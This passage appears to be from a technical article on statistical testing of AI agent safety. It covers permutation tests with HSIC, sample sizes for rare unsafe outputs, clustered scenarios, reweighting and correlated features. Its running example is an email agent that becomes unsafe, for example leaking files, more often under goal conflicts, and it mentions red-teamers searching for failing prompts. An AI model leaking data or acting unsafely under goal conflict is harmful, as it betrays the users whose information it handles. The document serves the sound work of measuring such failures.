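Suppose that a long email thread raises the email agent's unsafe rate from 6% to 10%. In 400 runs, half of them with a long thread, the tester would expect 20 unsafe runs with a long thread and 12 without. The p-value for that difference is about 0.2, so the test would not flag a factor that increases unsafe behaviour by two-thirds. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about −1 to +9 percentage points. The interval is more informative than the p-value because it shows how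 large an effect is still consistent with the data.

To support the claim that a factor makes no important difference, the tester must choose the smallest difference that would be important, say 3 percentage points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. The email agent's 400 runs are too few for this, because even if the unsafe runs split 16 to 16, the interval would extend about 5 points in each direction.

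Even a narrow interval wouldn't rule out an effect that appears only in combination with another factor. If the judge misses a certain kind of leak, a factor that causes only such leaks will look harmless at any sample size.

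## How the runs must be sampled

The permutation test keeps its stated false positive rate only if the sampling makes every pairing of factor values and labels equally likely when the factor has no influence.

A four-run example shows how this can fail. Let the factor be (0, 0, 1, 1), and suppose two runs are unsafe. As in the earlier example, a perfect match between factor and label, in either direction, has a p-value of about 1/3. Now suppose the first two runs use one prompt, the last two use another, and the agent always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The labels can then only be (1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Both match the factor perfectly, so the highest HSIC occurs every time, whether or not the factor matters, yet the test's p-value is still about 1/3.

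### Drawing the factor at random

A sequence is *exchangeable* if reordering it doesn't change its joint distribution. Let X be the sequence of the factor's values in all the runs, and Y the sequence of labels. Shuffling is valid if the whole sequence X is independent of the whole sequence Y and at least one of them is exchangeable. If X is exchangeable, for example, reordering it doesn't change the joint distribution of X and Y, because the two are independent, so every pairing is equally likely.

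*A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* (Li, Mueller and Yao, 2025) notes that exchangeability is a weaker condition than being i.i.d. Suppose the tester shuffles 400 cards, half marked "goal conflict", and deals one to each run. The draws aren't independent, because each conflict card dealt leaves fewer in the deck, but they are exchangeable. Dealing cards is therefore as valid as tossing a coin for each run, and it guarantees two groups of 200.

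Either method makes the test valid for the null hypothesis that changing the factor's values would not have affected the output of any run. Under this hypothesis, the labels contain no information about the draws, so X is independent of Y. The draws also make X exchangeable, and the labels can follow any pattern.

The agent's behaviour can therefore drift during the study without causing extra false alarms. Suppose an update halfway through raises the unsafe rate from 4% to 12%, and goal conflict has no effect. If the tester did all the runs without a conflict first, the expected counts would be 8 unsafe runs without a conflict and 24 with one, the same as in the original table. With random draws, each group has about 100 runs from each period, and the expected counts are 16 and 16.

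The input draws must not depend on earlier outputs. If the tester adds more goal conflicts whenever the agent has recently been unsafe, the conflicts will cluster in periods when the unsafe rate is high for other reasons.

### Why marginal independence needs independent runs

HSIC is also zero under a weaker null hypothesis, *marginal independence*, under which a factor can have effects that cancel out when averaged over everything else. Random draws alone don't make the test valid for this hypothesis.

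Suppose a company serves one of two model versions, chosen by a coin toss. The first version's output is unsafe exactly when the scenario mentions a human reviewer, and the second's exactly when it doesn't. Averaged over the two versions, the unsafe rate is 50% with or without a reviewer, so the reviewer and the label are marginally independent. If the company tosses the coin for every run, the runs are i.i.d. and the test has the correct level. If it tosses the coin once for the whole study, the reviewer determines the label in all 400 runs, and the test rejects independence every time.

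That rejection is evidence that the reviewer has some effect, but not that a reviewer changes the average unsafe rate. To show a change in the average, a tester needs independent runs as well as random draws.

### Forty scenarios with ten runs each

Testers often sample several answers to each prompt. Suppose the email agent's 400 runs are 10 runs of each of 40 scenarios, and 20 of the scenarios contain a goal conflict. Suppose also that the labels of two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3. At a base rate of 8%, if one run of a scenario is unsafe, another run of it has a 36% chance of being unsafe (0.08 + 0.3 × 0.92).

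If a single label has variance v, the average of m labels with correlation ρ between every pair has variance

(v/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the *design effect*. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the average for a scenario has 3.7 times the variance of an average of ten independent labels. For a factor that is fixed within each scenario, the 400 runs carry as much information as about 108 independent runs (400/3.7).

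Ordinary shuffling splits up the scenarios, so it underestimates how much the two groups differ by chance. At the 5% level, the test would give a false positive about 31% of the time. Dividing the chi-squared statistic for goal conflict by 3.7 reduces it from 8.70 to 2.35 and raises the p-value from 0.003 to about 0.13.

Repeating each scenario more often adds little information. Running each one 100 times, for 4,000 runs in total, would give as much information as 130 independent runs, and more repeats could never raise this above 133. Running 400 different scenarios once each would give 400 independent runs. Marrel and Iooss (2026) describe HSIC screening as efficient in practice from about 100 runs of a single random sample. By that standard, the 400 clustered runs are only just enough.

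The loss of information depends on how the tester assigns the factor:

| Assignment of the factor | Equivalent independent runs | False alarms with ordinary shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within each scenario | 108 | 31% |
| Drawn afresh for each run | about 400 | 5% |
| Present in exactly 5 of each scenario's 10 runs | 571 | 2% |

The third design gives the most information because it compares runs of the same scenario, so differences between scenarios cancel out. The table assumes that a factor has the same effect in every scenario. If its effect varies, conclusions about new scenarios still depend on a sample of only 40 scenarios.

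Scenario templates cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. A tester can produce 400 different prompts from eight templates by changing the names, dates and amounts, but runs from one template still tend to have similar labels. The best fix is to write more templates. If that is impractical, the tester should draw the factor separately for each run, or treat each template as one scenario in the test.

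### Shuffling whole scenarios or within them

When a factor is fixed within each scenario, the tester should keep each scenario's ten labels together and shuffle which scenarios count as having the factor. This is valid if the tester chose the 20 goal-conflict scenarios at random. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 scenarios out of 40, which is more than enough for the test. With six templates, three of them with a goal conflict, there are only 20 ways. Swapping the two groups gives the same HSIC, so the p-value is at least 2/20, or 0.1, and the test can't reject at the 5% level however strong the effect is.

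If a factor varies within scenarios, the tester can restrict the shuffling of labels to runs of the same scenario. This works even if the factor is more common in some scenarios than in others, as long as its values are in random order within each scenario. Scenarios in which all ten runs have the same label contribute nothing, and there may be many of them at a base rate of 8%.

Shuffling within scenarios can't test a factor that is fixed within them. If all ten runs of a scenario have a goal conflict, shuffling their labels changes nothing, so every shuffle gives the original HSIC and the p-value is 1.

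With one factor and one label, shuffling the factor's values is equivalent to shuffling the labels. This isn't true of statistics that use several factors at once. Sarazin (2024) explains in *Towards more interpretable kernel-based sensitivity analysis* that shuffling the labels then tests whether all the factors together are independent of the label. To test one factor, the tester has to shuffle that factor's values and leave the other factors in place.

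### Conversations, memory and caches

The turns of a conversation aren't separate runs, because the agent sees its earlier turns and may continue a pattern it has started. The simplest fix is to count the whole conversation as one run and label it 1 if any turn is unsafe. If the tester needs a label for every turn, they should keep the factor fixed within each conversation and shuffle whole conversations in the test.

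Some methods can test a single long sequence. One shifts the factor's sequence in time relative to the labels, which preserves the order within each sequence. Another, the *wild bootstrap*, multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights that change slowly over time. These methods need long, stable sequences, so they suit months of deployment logs better than a conversation of 20 turns.

An agent with memory can carry information from one run to the next. If it saves a note after leaking a file, the note may make another leak more likely, whatever the next scenario contains. The tester should clear the memory before every run. If that is impossible, the tester should treat all runs between two resets as one session, draw the factor once per session, and shuffle whole sessions.

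A service may also cache its answers and return the same one whenever it receives the same prompt. The ten runs of a scenario then have a correlation of 1, and the 400 runs provide only as much information as 40. Long answers that match word for word suggest caching if the model is supposed to choose its words partly at random. The tester can turn the cache off or put a different reference number in each prompt. A cache that stores only the model's intermediate calculations is harmless, because the model still generates a new answer.

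### Updates during the study

Random draws protect against an update only if the probabilities of the draws stay the same. Suppose that goal conflict has no effect, but an update halfway through raises the unsafe rate from 4% to 12%. At the same time, the tester raises the share of scenarios with a goal conflict from 30% to 70%. The expected counts are:

| | Runs with conflict | Unsafe | Runs without conflict | Unsafe |
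|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60 | 2.4 | 140 | 5.6 |
| After the update | 140 | 16.8 | 60 | 7.2 |
| Total | 200 | 19.2 | 200 | 12.8 |

The overall unsafe rate is 9.6% with a conflict and 6.4% without one, although within each period the rate is the same with or without a conflict. With 400 runs the difference would usually not be significant, but with 4,000 it would have a p-value of about 0.0002. The tester can avoid this problem by requesting a fixed model version, or correct for it afterwards by shuffling labels only among runs from the same period.

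Li and colleagues developed a test that can help detect updates that companies don't announce. It computes the average similarity of all pairs of data points that are at most a given distance apart in the sequence. It repeats this for every distance and finds the largest gap from what the overall average predicts. Drift and clustering can both produce such a gap. The tester has to keep the runs in the order they took place, because shuffling them would hide the pattern. A rejection doesn't invalidate the screening if the factors were random, but it is a good reason to check the logs for an update or a memory that wasn't cleared.

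### Latin hypercubes and other space-filling designs

Engineers often spread their runs evenly over the range of each input instead of drawing them independently. Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2024), in *Quantization-based LHS for dependent inputs*, describe the most common method, *Latin hypercube sampling*:

1. Divide the range of each input into n equal intervals, where n is the number of runs.
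2. For each input, assign the intervals to the runs in a random order.
3. Draw a random value within each assigned interval.

With 400 runs and context lengths from 0 to 100,000 tokens, each 250-token interval would contain exactly one run. The method often makes averages more precise, and at worst it multiplies their variance by n/(n − 1). Sarazin also gives another reason to spread the runs: engineers later use them to build a fast approximation of the simulator.

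*Robust estimation with latin hypercube sampling* (2025) notes that Latin hypercube runs aren't i.i.d., because two runs can never fall in the same interval of an input's range. A contributor to the OpenTURNS user forum discussion *I am trying to perform screening with HSIC coeff* explains that the HSIC estimates are still usable with these designs, but that the tests no longer have a guaranteed level.

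That warning is too broad because it includes the plain Latin hypercube. Step 2 puts each input's values in a random order, independently of the other inputs. If an input has no effect at all, its values are exchangeable and independent of the outputs, so the permutation test keeps its level.

The guarantee no longer holds for marginal independence. In the earlier example, an agent is unsafe exactly when only one of two factors is present. If the design includes each factor in exactly 200 of the 400 runs, and k runs have both, then 200 − k have only the first and 200 − k have only the second. The number of unsafe runs is therefore the same with and without the first factor, so HSIC is exactly zero in every such study and the false-alarm rate is 0% instead of 5%. The test is too cautious in this example, but it may not be in others.

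Optimised designs lose even the guarantee for inputs with no effect. Each is selected from many hypercubes to spread the points better or to reduce correlations between inputs, so the order of one input's values depends on the order of the others. Shuffling then creates chance correlations that the original design had excluded.

In 2021, El Amri and Marrel proposed a *conditional randomisation test* as a solution for some space-filling designs. The test keeps the other inputs and the outputs fixed, and redraws the tested input while preserving its dependence on the other inputs. According to the forum discussion, OpenTURNS had not yet implemented their work. Université Rennes 2's *Offre de stage en statistique* advertises a research internship, supervised by Meynaoui, that aims in part to develop a test with the correct large-sample level under Latin hypercube sampling.

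Independent random draws are usually the better choice for an AI system, because two-valued factors have no range to cover evenly, and assigning their values by dealing shuffled cards already balances the groups.

### Prompts found by searching for failures

Red-teamers search for prompts that make a system fail, often by changing a prompt repeatedly until it does. Adding these prompts to the random runs would provide more of the rare unsafe outputs, but it would bias the sample, because the search selects runs by their label and usually also favours certain factor values.

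Suppose a long email thread has no effect on the agent. Among 400 random runs, 16 of the 200 with a long thread are unsafe, and so are 16 of the 200 without one. A search tool that works by adding text then finds 40 more unsafe prompts, all with long threads. In the pooled data, 56 of 240 runs with a long thread are unsafe (23%), compared with 16 of 200 without one (8%), and the p-value is about 0.00002. Shuffling can't correct this, because the search could add only unsafe runs with long threads.

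The searched prompts can't be tested alone either, because they are all unsafe and the label doesn't vary. They still show that a failure is possible and suggest factors to include in a new random experiment. A tester can also take one failing prompt as a base scenario and draw the factors around it at random. This test is valid, but its conclusions apply only to variations on that prompt.

Discarding runs can cause the same bias. If the agent crashes more often when the context is long, and mostly while attempting something unsafe, dropping the crashed runs makes long contexts look safer than they are. The tester should decide beforehand how to label crashes, refusals and timeouts.

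### Results depend on the input distribution

HSIC measures dependence under the input distribution the tester chose. Suppose a goal conflict raises the unsafe rate from 4% to 20%, but only if the agent has permission to delete messages. If half the scenarios grant permission, the average rates are 12% with a conflict and 4% without one, and HSIC is 0.0016. If only 5% grant it, the rates are 4.8% and 4%, and HSIC is 100 times smaller. The agent is the same in both cases, but a test with 400 runs would probably detect the effect only in the first.

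A factor that passes the test is influential for the scenarios tested and the probabilities used to draw them. If the tester wants results that apply to deployment, those probabilities should match how often each feature occurs there. If the goal is to find dangers in unusual conditions, it makes sense to sample those conditions more often, but the resulting base rate won't be the deployment rate.

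A tester can sometimes reweight existing runs instead of making new ones, but weighting can't supply information about a condition that was never sampled. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* (2022) deals with uncertainty about the input distribution, and uses a sample from one known distribution to estimate HSIC under another that covers the same values. Each run's weight is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. To reduce the share of scenarios with deletion permission from 50% to 5%, the tester gives runs with permission a weight of 0.1 and the others a weight of 1.9. The 400 weighted runs are then only about as informative as 221 unweighted ones. To test goal conflict with these weights, the tester should shuffle the goal-conflict values and leave each weight attached to its run.

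### Dummy factors

A *dummy factor* is one that the tester knows has no effect. For example, *Use of HSIC-based sensitivity analysis for functional data* (Marrel and El Amri, 2022) includes a test function with three inputs, one of which doesn't appear in its formula. For the email agent, the tester can toss a coin for each run and record the result without putting it in the scenario. At the 5% level, the test should flag about 5% of these dummy factors.

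A dummy factor is informative only if the tester assigns it in the same way as the real factor. If the tester tosses a separate coin for each run, the dummy is exchangeable and independent of the labels, so it will pass however badly the runs are clustered. This dummy can reveal only coding errors, such as ignoring ties. To check the test for a factor that is fixed within each scenario, the tester needs a dummy that is also fixed within each scenario.

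Dummies of this kind need no extra runs, so the tester can generate 1,000 of them on a computer. A valid test would flag around 50 of them, while ordinary shuffling in the study with 40 scenarios would flag around 300. The same dummies can also be used to correct the test. If each one marks 20 scenarios at random, comparing the HSIC of goal conflict with the HSIC values of the dummies is the same as shuffling whole scenarios.

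The tester can also put a dummy feature in the prompt, such as a meaningless reference number that is either odd or even. This can reveal a judge that reacts to irrelevant text. But the language model being tested might react to it too, so a positive result doesn't prove that the test is miscalibrated.

### A sampling protocol

1. Define the scenarios that the conclusions should cover, and write down the probability of each factor value.
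2. Fix the number of runs, the unsafe label, the kernels and the tests, and decide how to label crashes and refusals.
3. Write as many different scenarios as possible. Run each one once, unless the aim is to compare factor values within the same scenario.
4. Draw each factor's values with a random number generator, independently of the other factors and of earlier outputs. Do this separately for each run where possible, and record which factors are fixed for a whole scenario, conversation or session.
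5. Put the runs in random order, but record the order and the time of each run.
6. Request a fixed model version, turn off response caching, and clear the agent's memory before every run.
7. Keep every run, and store prompts found by searching in a separate dataset.
8. Generate dummy factors at the same level as the real ones. If the test flags far more or far fewer than 5% of them, find the cause before looking at the real p-values.
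9. Test each factor by shuffling at the level at which it was random, such as whole scenarios for a factor drawn once per scenario. If its probabilities changed during the study, shuffle only within periods when they were constant.
10. Publish the input probabilities and the number of distinct scenarios along with the results.

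## How many runs are needed when unsafe outputs are rare

If the email agent's base rate were 1% instead of 8%, 400 runs would contain about 4 unsafe ones. Even if all four had a goal conflict, the permutation test would give a p-value of 0.12. For a factor present in half of the runs, the p-value can fall below 0.05 only with at least 6 unsafe runs, and with exactly 6, all of them must have the factor or all must lack it. A tester therefore has to decide how many unsafe runs are needed, then divide by the base rate to estimate the total number of runs.

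### Why the count of unsafe runs matters most

For a 0/1 label, HSIC is 2p²(1 − p)² times the squared MMD between the factor's distributions in unsafe and safe runs, where p is the base rate. If the factor had no influence, the estimate from n runs would still average 2p(1 − p)(1 − a)/n, where a is the average similarity between the factor values of two different runs. Dividing the first quantity by the second shows how far a real effect stands out from chance:

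np(1 − p) · MMD² / (1 − a)

For goal conflict this is 29.4 × 0.148 / 0.5 = 8.7, the chi-squared value found earlier.

The number of runs matters only through np(1 − p), which equals n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) for n₁ unsafe and n₀ safe runs. With 32 unsafe and 368 safe runs, it is 29.4. Ten times as many safe runs would raise it to 31.7, and it would stay below 32 however many more were added. Adding 32 unsafe runs instead would raise it to 54.5.

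*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves a similar result for logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an event as a weighted sum of the inputs. When events are rare, the error in the estimated weights shrinks with the square root of the number of events, however many non-events there are.

### A factor that doubles the unsafe rate

The standard sample-size formula for comparing two rates appears in a guide for education researchers by Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*:

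runs per group = (z₁ + z₂)² · [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the unsafe rates without and with the factor. The gap between the observed rates has to be at least z₁ standard errors wide to pass the test. The true gap has to be z₂ standard errors wider than that for the observed gap to pass 80% of the time. *Statistical primer*, a guide to power calculations, lists z₁ = 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ = 0.842 for 80% power.

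For a factor that is present in half of the runs and doubles the unsafe rate, with a base rate of 8%, the steps are:

1. The two rates average 8% and one is twice the other, so they are 5.33% and 10.67%.
2. The term in square brackets is 0.0505 + 0.0953 = 0.1458.
3. The squared gap is 0.0533² = 0.00284, and 0.1458 divided by this is about 51.3.
4. (1.960 + 0.842)² is 7.85.
5. 7.85 × 51.3 is about 402 runs per group, or about 800 in total.

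With 12 factors, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each test to 0.42% and raises z₁ to 2.865. The 7.85 in step 4 becomes 13.74, and the total rises to about 1,400 runs.

| Base rate | Rates without and with the factor | Runs for one test | Unsafe runs among them | Runs for 12 tests | Unsafe runs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5.33%, 10.67% | 800 | 64 | 1,400 | 113 |
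| 1% | 0.67%, 1.33% | 7,000 | 70 | 12,200 | 122 |

The total number of runs needed differs almost ninefold between the two base rates, but the number of unsafe runs hardly changes. When unsafe outputs are rare, a single test at the 5% level needs nearly 200 unsafe runs to detect a 50% increase, about 70 to detect a doubling, and 31 to detect a tripling.

These figures are slightly optimistic because the permutation test needs about 9% more runs, as its true level with a 0/1 label is usually a little below 5%. If the factor is present in only a tenth of the runs, the tester needs about 2,800 runs instead of 800 for the same two rates. If the tester runs each scenario ten times and keeps the factor the same in all ten, the design effect of 3.7 from the earlier example raises the 800 runs to about 3,000.

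By the same formula, the email agent's 400 runs had about a 50% chance of detecting a factor that doubles the unsafe rate, and about a 19% chance after the Bonferroni correction. The factors it detects will tend to look worse than they are. With 32 unsafe runs, the test detects a factor only if those runs split 22 to 10 or more unevenly, so a factor that truly doubles the unsafe rate is detected only when the observed increase is at least 2.2-fold. Naqvi and colleagues therefore warn against planning a study around the effect seen in a small pilot.

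A pilot may be too small to measure the base rate. If 1% of runs are unsafe, there's a 60% chance that 50 runs include no unsafe ones. One solution is to keep running until there are 70 unsafe runs, setting each factor by a coin toss in every run. The permutation test stays valid because the stopping point depends only on the labels, which contain no information about a factor that has no effect. Stopping as soon as a p-value falls below 5% is not valid.

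### Factors with many values

When a factor has more values, gaps can arise by chance in more ways, so the cut-off is higher. The table shows the runs needed for one test at the 5% level and 80% power, using equality kernels. It assumes that each factor's values are equally likely and that the factor explains the same share of the label's variance as the two-valued factor above.

| Values of the factor | 8% base rate | 1% base rate |
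|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 10,600 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 14,000 |
| 101 | 4,200 | 36,000 |

The number of runs needed also depends on how the unsafe rate varies across inputs. If one of ten system prompts doubles the unsafe rate and the other nine all have the same rate, the test needs about 2,400 runs at an 8% base rate.

*USP* (Berrett and Samworth, 2021) studies a permutation test for tables with many cells, using a statistic that estimates HSIC with equality kernels. On a table of marital status and education for 300 people, Pearson's chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.02, and the USP test gave 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 shuffles. One dataset can't show which test has more power, but in two simulated settings in *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests* (2020), the USP test had more power than Pearson's, whether or not Pearson's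 used shuffling.

That advantage may not hold when a dangerous value is rare. HSIC weights each value's gap in unsafe rate by the square of the value's frequency, while chi-squared weights it by the frequency. If the dangerous system prompt appears in only 2% of runs, a chi-squared test with shuffling is probably better.

A text factor, such as the free wording of an instruction, may have a different value in every run. The equality kernel is then useless, and the number of runs needed depends on how well another kernel groups the texts. A smooth kernel on embeddings can make the text behave like a factor with a few values if similar wordings have similar unsafe rates. But the test may need tens of thousands of runs if unsafe outputs depend on a detail that barely changes the embedding.

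Tests that save time by replacing the shuffles with a fixed cut-off can also raise too many false alarms when embeddings are long. In *A Martingale Kernel Independence Test* (2026), one such test had a false-alarm rate of 36% with 500 dimensions and 500 samples, and still 7% with 16,000 samples. The permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate at the chosen level here, but it can't make up for the missing power.

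### Why simulators need fewer runs

Meynaoui, Marrel and Laurent say in *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* that estimating HSIC takes a few hundred simulations in practice. This is realistic for a typical simulator, because every run outputs a number that gives some information, and one or two inputs often dominate.

The loss-of-coolant study by Iooss and Marrel (2019), *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments with large number of inputs*, is a good example. Like their 2017 study, it had 27 uncertain inputs, and the output was the highest temperature that the fuel rods' casing reached during the accident. Iooss and Marrel made 500 runs with a space-filling Latin hypercube and tested each input at the 10% level, using resampling. Eleven inputs passed:

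| Inputs | Normalised HSIC |
|---|---|
| Friction between steam and water in the hot legs (the pipes leaving the reactor) | 0.39 |
| Minimum stable film temperature | 0.04 |
| Two other friction inputs | 0.02 each |
| Seven others | 0.01 each |

As in the 2017 study, the number of runs made little difference. Between 300 and 500 runs, only two or three of the weakest inputs changed. A fast approximation built on the eleven inputs explained 90% of the variance in 600 further runs, so the screening can't have dropped much of importance. It probably kept some inputs that don't matter, because adding the last two of the eleven didn't improve the approximation, and a test at the 10% level would pass one or two inputs by chance on average if the other 16 or so had no influence.

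A factor that doubles the unsafe rate has a normalised HSIC of about 0.01 at an 8% base rate and 0.001 at 1%. These values are level with or well below those of the weakest inputs in the coolant study, though the comparison is rough because the kernels differ. For two-valued variables, the number of runs needed for one test at the 5% level is about 7.85 divided by the normalised HSIC. An input at 0.39 would need about 20 runs, and one at 0.001 would need nearly 8,000.

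Engineers who study rare events also get too few runs in which the event occurs, but they can often loosen the threshold that defines it. Spagnol and colleagues relaxed the limits in their optimisation problems until a few hundred runs satisfied them. If 1% of an AI system's runs are unsafe, collecting 300 unsafe runs would take about 30,000 runs. Scoring how unsafe each output is, instead of labelling it safe or unsafe, can help if near misses have the same causes as real failures.

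### Comparing fixed numbers of unsafe and safe runs

Sometimes runs are easy to produce or already exist, as in deployment logs, and most of the effort goes into reading each transcript to record its factors. The tester can then keep all the unsafe runs and a random sample of the safe ones. The test compares how common the factor is in the two groups.

The test is still valid when runs are selected only by their label. If the factor and label are independent in the full set of runs, the factor has the same distribution among unsafe runs as among safe ones, so shuffling the labels is justified. Adding prompts that a red-teamer found by searching is different, because that selection doesn't depend only on the label. Both groups also have to come from the same set of runs. Comparing unsafe runs from this month's logs with safe runs from last year's would pick up anything that changed in between.

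The table shows three ways of detecting a doubling at a 1% base rate, all with about 80% power at the 5% level. In each, n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) is about 70.

| Unsafe runs | Safe runs | Transcripts to read | Runs needed to find the unsafe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6,930 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 87 | 348 | 435 | 8,700 |
| 139 | 139 | 278 | 13,900 |

Sampling four safe runs for each unsafe one cuts the reading by 94% and requires only about a quarter more runs. Sampling equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs cuts the reading a little further but doubles the number of runs required. If running the agent is the main expense, sampling by outcome saves nothing.

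This method does not preserve the base rate. In the last design, half of the transcripts are unsafe because the tester chose them that way, so the tester can't use them to estimate that a factor raises the unsafe rate from 0.67% to 1.33%. The tester can still estimate the ratio of those two rates. Two-thirds of the unsafe runs have the factor, compared with half of the safe ones, so the odds of having it are 2 to 1 among unsafe runs and 1 to 1 among safe runs. When unsafe outputs are rare, the ratio of these odds is close to the ratio of the two unsafe rates.

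The tester can recover the rates by recording the share of safe runs kept. In logistic regression, Wang shows that dropping safe runs biases only the intercept, which sets the overall rate, and that adding the logarithm of this share to it corrects the bias. HSIC depends on the base rate, so values from a sample with safe runs dropped aren't comparable with values from a sample that keeps them all.

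Copying the unsafe runs to balance the groups is a mistake. Wang finds that this can make regression estimates less precise, and in a permutation test it also creates false alarms. Suppose 19 of the email agent's 32 unsafe runs have a factor with no effect, which gives a p-value of 0.27. If the tester includes each unsafe run ten times, the split becomes 190 to 130 and the p-value falls to about 0.007, although the copies add no information.

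### Drawing riskier inputs and reweighting

When running the agent is the main expense, the tester can make dangerous conditions more common in the tests. Suppose that 5% of deployment scenarios contain an email with a password in it, and that the agent is unsafe in 16% of these and in 0.2% of the rest. Overall, the agent is unsafe in about 1% of deployment scenarios. If the tester puts a password in half of the test scenarios, 400 runs will contain about 32 unsafe ones instead of about 4.

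The results then describe a more dangerous world than the real one. The tester can correct for this with the probability-ratio weights described earlier. Meynaoui, Marrel and Laurent's estimate of HSIC is then

trace(W K W H₁ L H₂) / n²

where W is a diagonal matrix of the weights, H₁ = I − (1/n)11ᵀW and H₂ = I − (1/n)W11ᵀ. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary estimate.

Meynaoui and colleagues tested the weighted estimates on a function of three inputs, which they drew uniformly between 0 and 1 although the intended distribution peaked in the middle. With fewer than 500 runs, the weighted estimates had more bias and variance than ordinary ones. With 700 or more, the two were similar. The ranking of the inputs was more robust, and was correct in 88% of repeats with 100 runs.

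They also note that more variable weights require more runs. A common measure of the loss of precision is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision. The weights here are 0.1 with a password and 1.9 without, as in the earlier example with deletion permission, so the effective size is again 221.

When the outcome is rare, the tester should also apply the formula to the unsafe runs alone. If all 32 of them have a password, they have equal weights and an effective size of 32. But there is a one in three chance that at least one of the 200 scenarios without a password also produces an unsafe output. One such run would have 19 times the weight of each of the others, and the effective number of unsafe runs would fall from 32 to 6.6. The weighted result would then depend heavily on that run's factor values.

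Changing several factors at once makes this worse, because the weights multiply. Raising the probability of one two-valued factor from 20% to 50% reduces the effective size of 400 runs to 294. Doing the same for all 12 factors reduces it to 10. It is therefore safest to change only one or two factors already known to be dangerous.

A tester who only wants to know which factors matter in dangerous conditions can leave out the weights and report the results for the riskier distribution. Some testers also alter the environment itself to make unsafe behaviour more common.

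### How fast any estimator can improve

Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026) prove in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* that there is a limit to how many runs a better estimator can save. A *minimax* lower bound concerns the worst case. For any estimator, there are distributions for which the error is at least as large as the bound with a probability that doesn't vanish. For HSIC, which they define as the unsquared norm, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Earlier proofs covered only numerical data and certain kernels, while this one also applies to data such as text, under mild conditions.

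The standard estimators already achieve this rate. A new estimator could reduce the error by a constant factor, but halving the worst-case error will always take about four times as many runs.

The bound applies to estimating HSIC, which is a separate problem from detecting a dependence. For categorical data, Berrett and Samworth report a matching result for detection. Their test reliably detects a squared norm above some constant divided by n, and no test can improve on that rate. Halving the gap between two unsafe rates divides the squared norm by four, so detecting the smaller gap again takes about four times as many runs. At an 8% base rate, 800 runs are enough to detect a gap of 5.3 percentage points, and a gap of 2.7 points takes about 3,200.

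Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues prove a bound for the MMD between two groups of n and m samples that is proportional to 1/√n + 1/√m. The smaller group therefore limits the precision of the estimate, just as the number of unsafe runs limits the power of the test.

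## When input features are correlated with each other

So far, the email agent's factors have varied independently. Suppose the tester instead uses a collection of existing scenarios, in which a goal conflict usually arrives in a message from a manager. Half of the scenarios have a goal conflict and half have a manager's message. The two features match, meaning that both are present or both absent, in 90% of runs. The goal conflict raises the unsafe rate from 4% to 12%, and the manager's message does nothing. The expected counts in 400 runs are:

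| | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, manager's message | 180 | 21.6 | 12% |
| Conflict, no manager's message | 20 | 2.4 | 12% |
| No conflict, manager's message | 20 | 0.8 | 4% |
| No conflict, no manager's message | 180 | 7.2 | 4% |

The unsafe rate is 11.2% in the 200 runs with a manager's message (22.4 unsafe runs) and 4.8% in the 200 without one (9.6 unsafe runs). The chi-squared statistic is 5.57 and the p-value is 0.018, so an HSIC test at the 5% level would flag the message. That result is correct, because the message and the label are dependent. With 2,000 runs at the same rates, the p-value would be below one in a million.

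The manager's message is a *proxy* for the goal conflict. The goal conflict is a *confounder*, a variable that is linked to the feature under test and also affects the outcome.

### Where the correlations come from

Correlated features are normal in logged user prompts, because nobody sets each feature separately. A user who pastes in a long document may also give more detailed instructions, write more formally and have more at stake. Each company's system prompt also comes with its own users, tools and language. If the rate of unsafe outputs differs between companies, most features that differ between them will be associated with it.

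Correlations also arise when the tester measures features after the text is written. Suppose a language model writes each scenario from randomly drawn factors, and the tester then counts the words. Describing a goal conflict takes an extra paragraph, so scenarios with a conflict are longer, and the test may flag word count. The random draw supports a causal conclusion about the goal conflict but not about word count, because word count was not randomized. The measured effect of the goal conflict also includes the effects of everything else the writing model changed along with it, such as the extra length.

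Drawing each feature independently at random prevents the problem. If a fair coin flip decides whether each feature is present, two features will match in half of all runs on average, and in 400 runs the share will usually be between 45% and 55%. At 55%, the goal conflict would create a gap of only 0.8 percentage points between runs with and without a manager's message. The permutation test already allows for chance imbalances of this size.

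### Comparing runs that match on the other feature

If the data already exist, the tester can check whether the unsafe rate still varies with the manager's message among runs with the same goal-conflict value. The message and the label are *conditionally independent* given goal conflict if they are independent at each goal-conflict value. The table above meets this condition, because the unsafe rate is 12% in both rows with a conflict and 4% in both rows without one.

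*Stratification* tests this directly. The tester computes HSIC for the message separately in runs with and without a conflict, adds the two values, and compares the total with the totals obtained after shuffling the message only within each group. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) points out that conditioning on a variable with a few distinct values reduces to ordinary independence testing. The permutation test therefore keeps its level if the runs are independent.

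The disadvantage is a loss of power. To show that the goal conflict matters apart from the message, the tester has to compare runs with the same message value, and only 40 of the 400 runs have one feature without the other. The chi-squared statistic for goal conflict falls from 8.70 to about 3.2, and its p-value rises to about 0.08. Making up the loss would take about 2.8 times as many runs. If the features matched in 99% of runs, it would take 25 times as many, and if they always matched, no amount of data could separate their effects.

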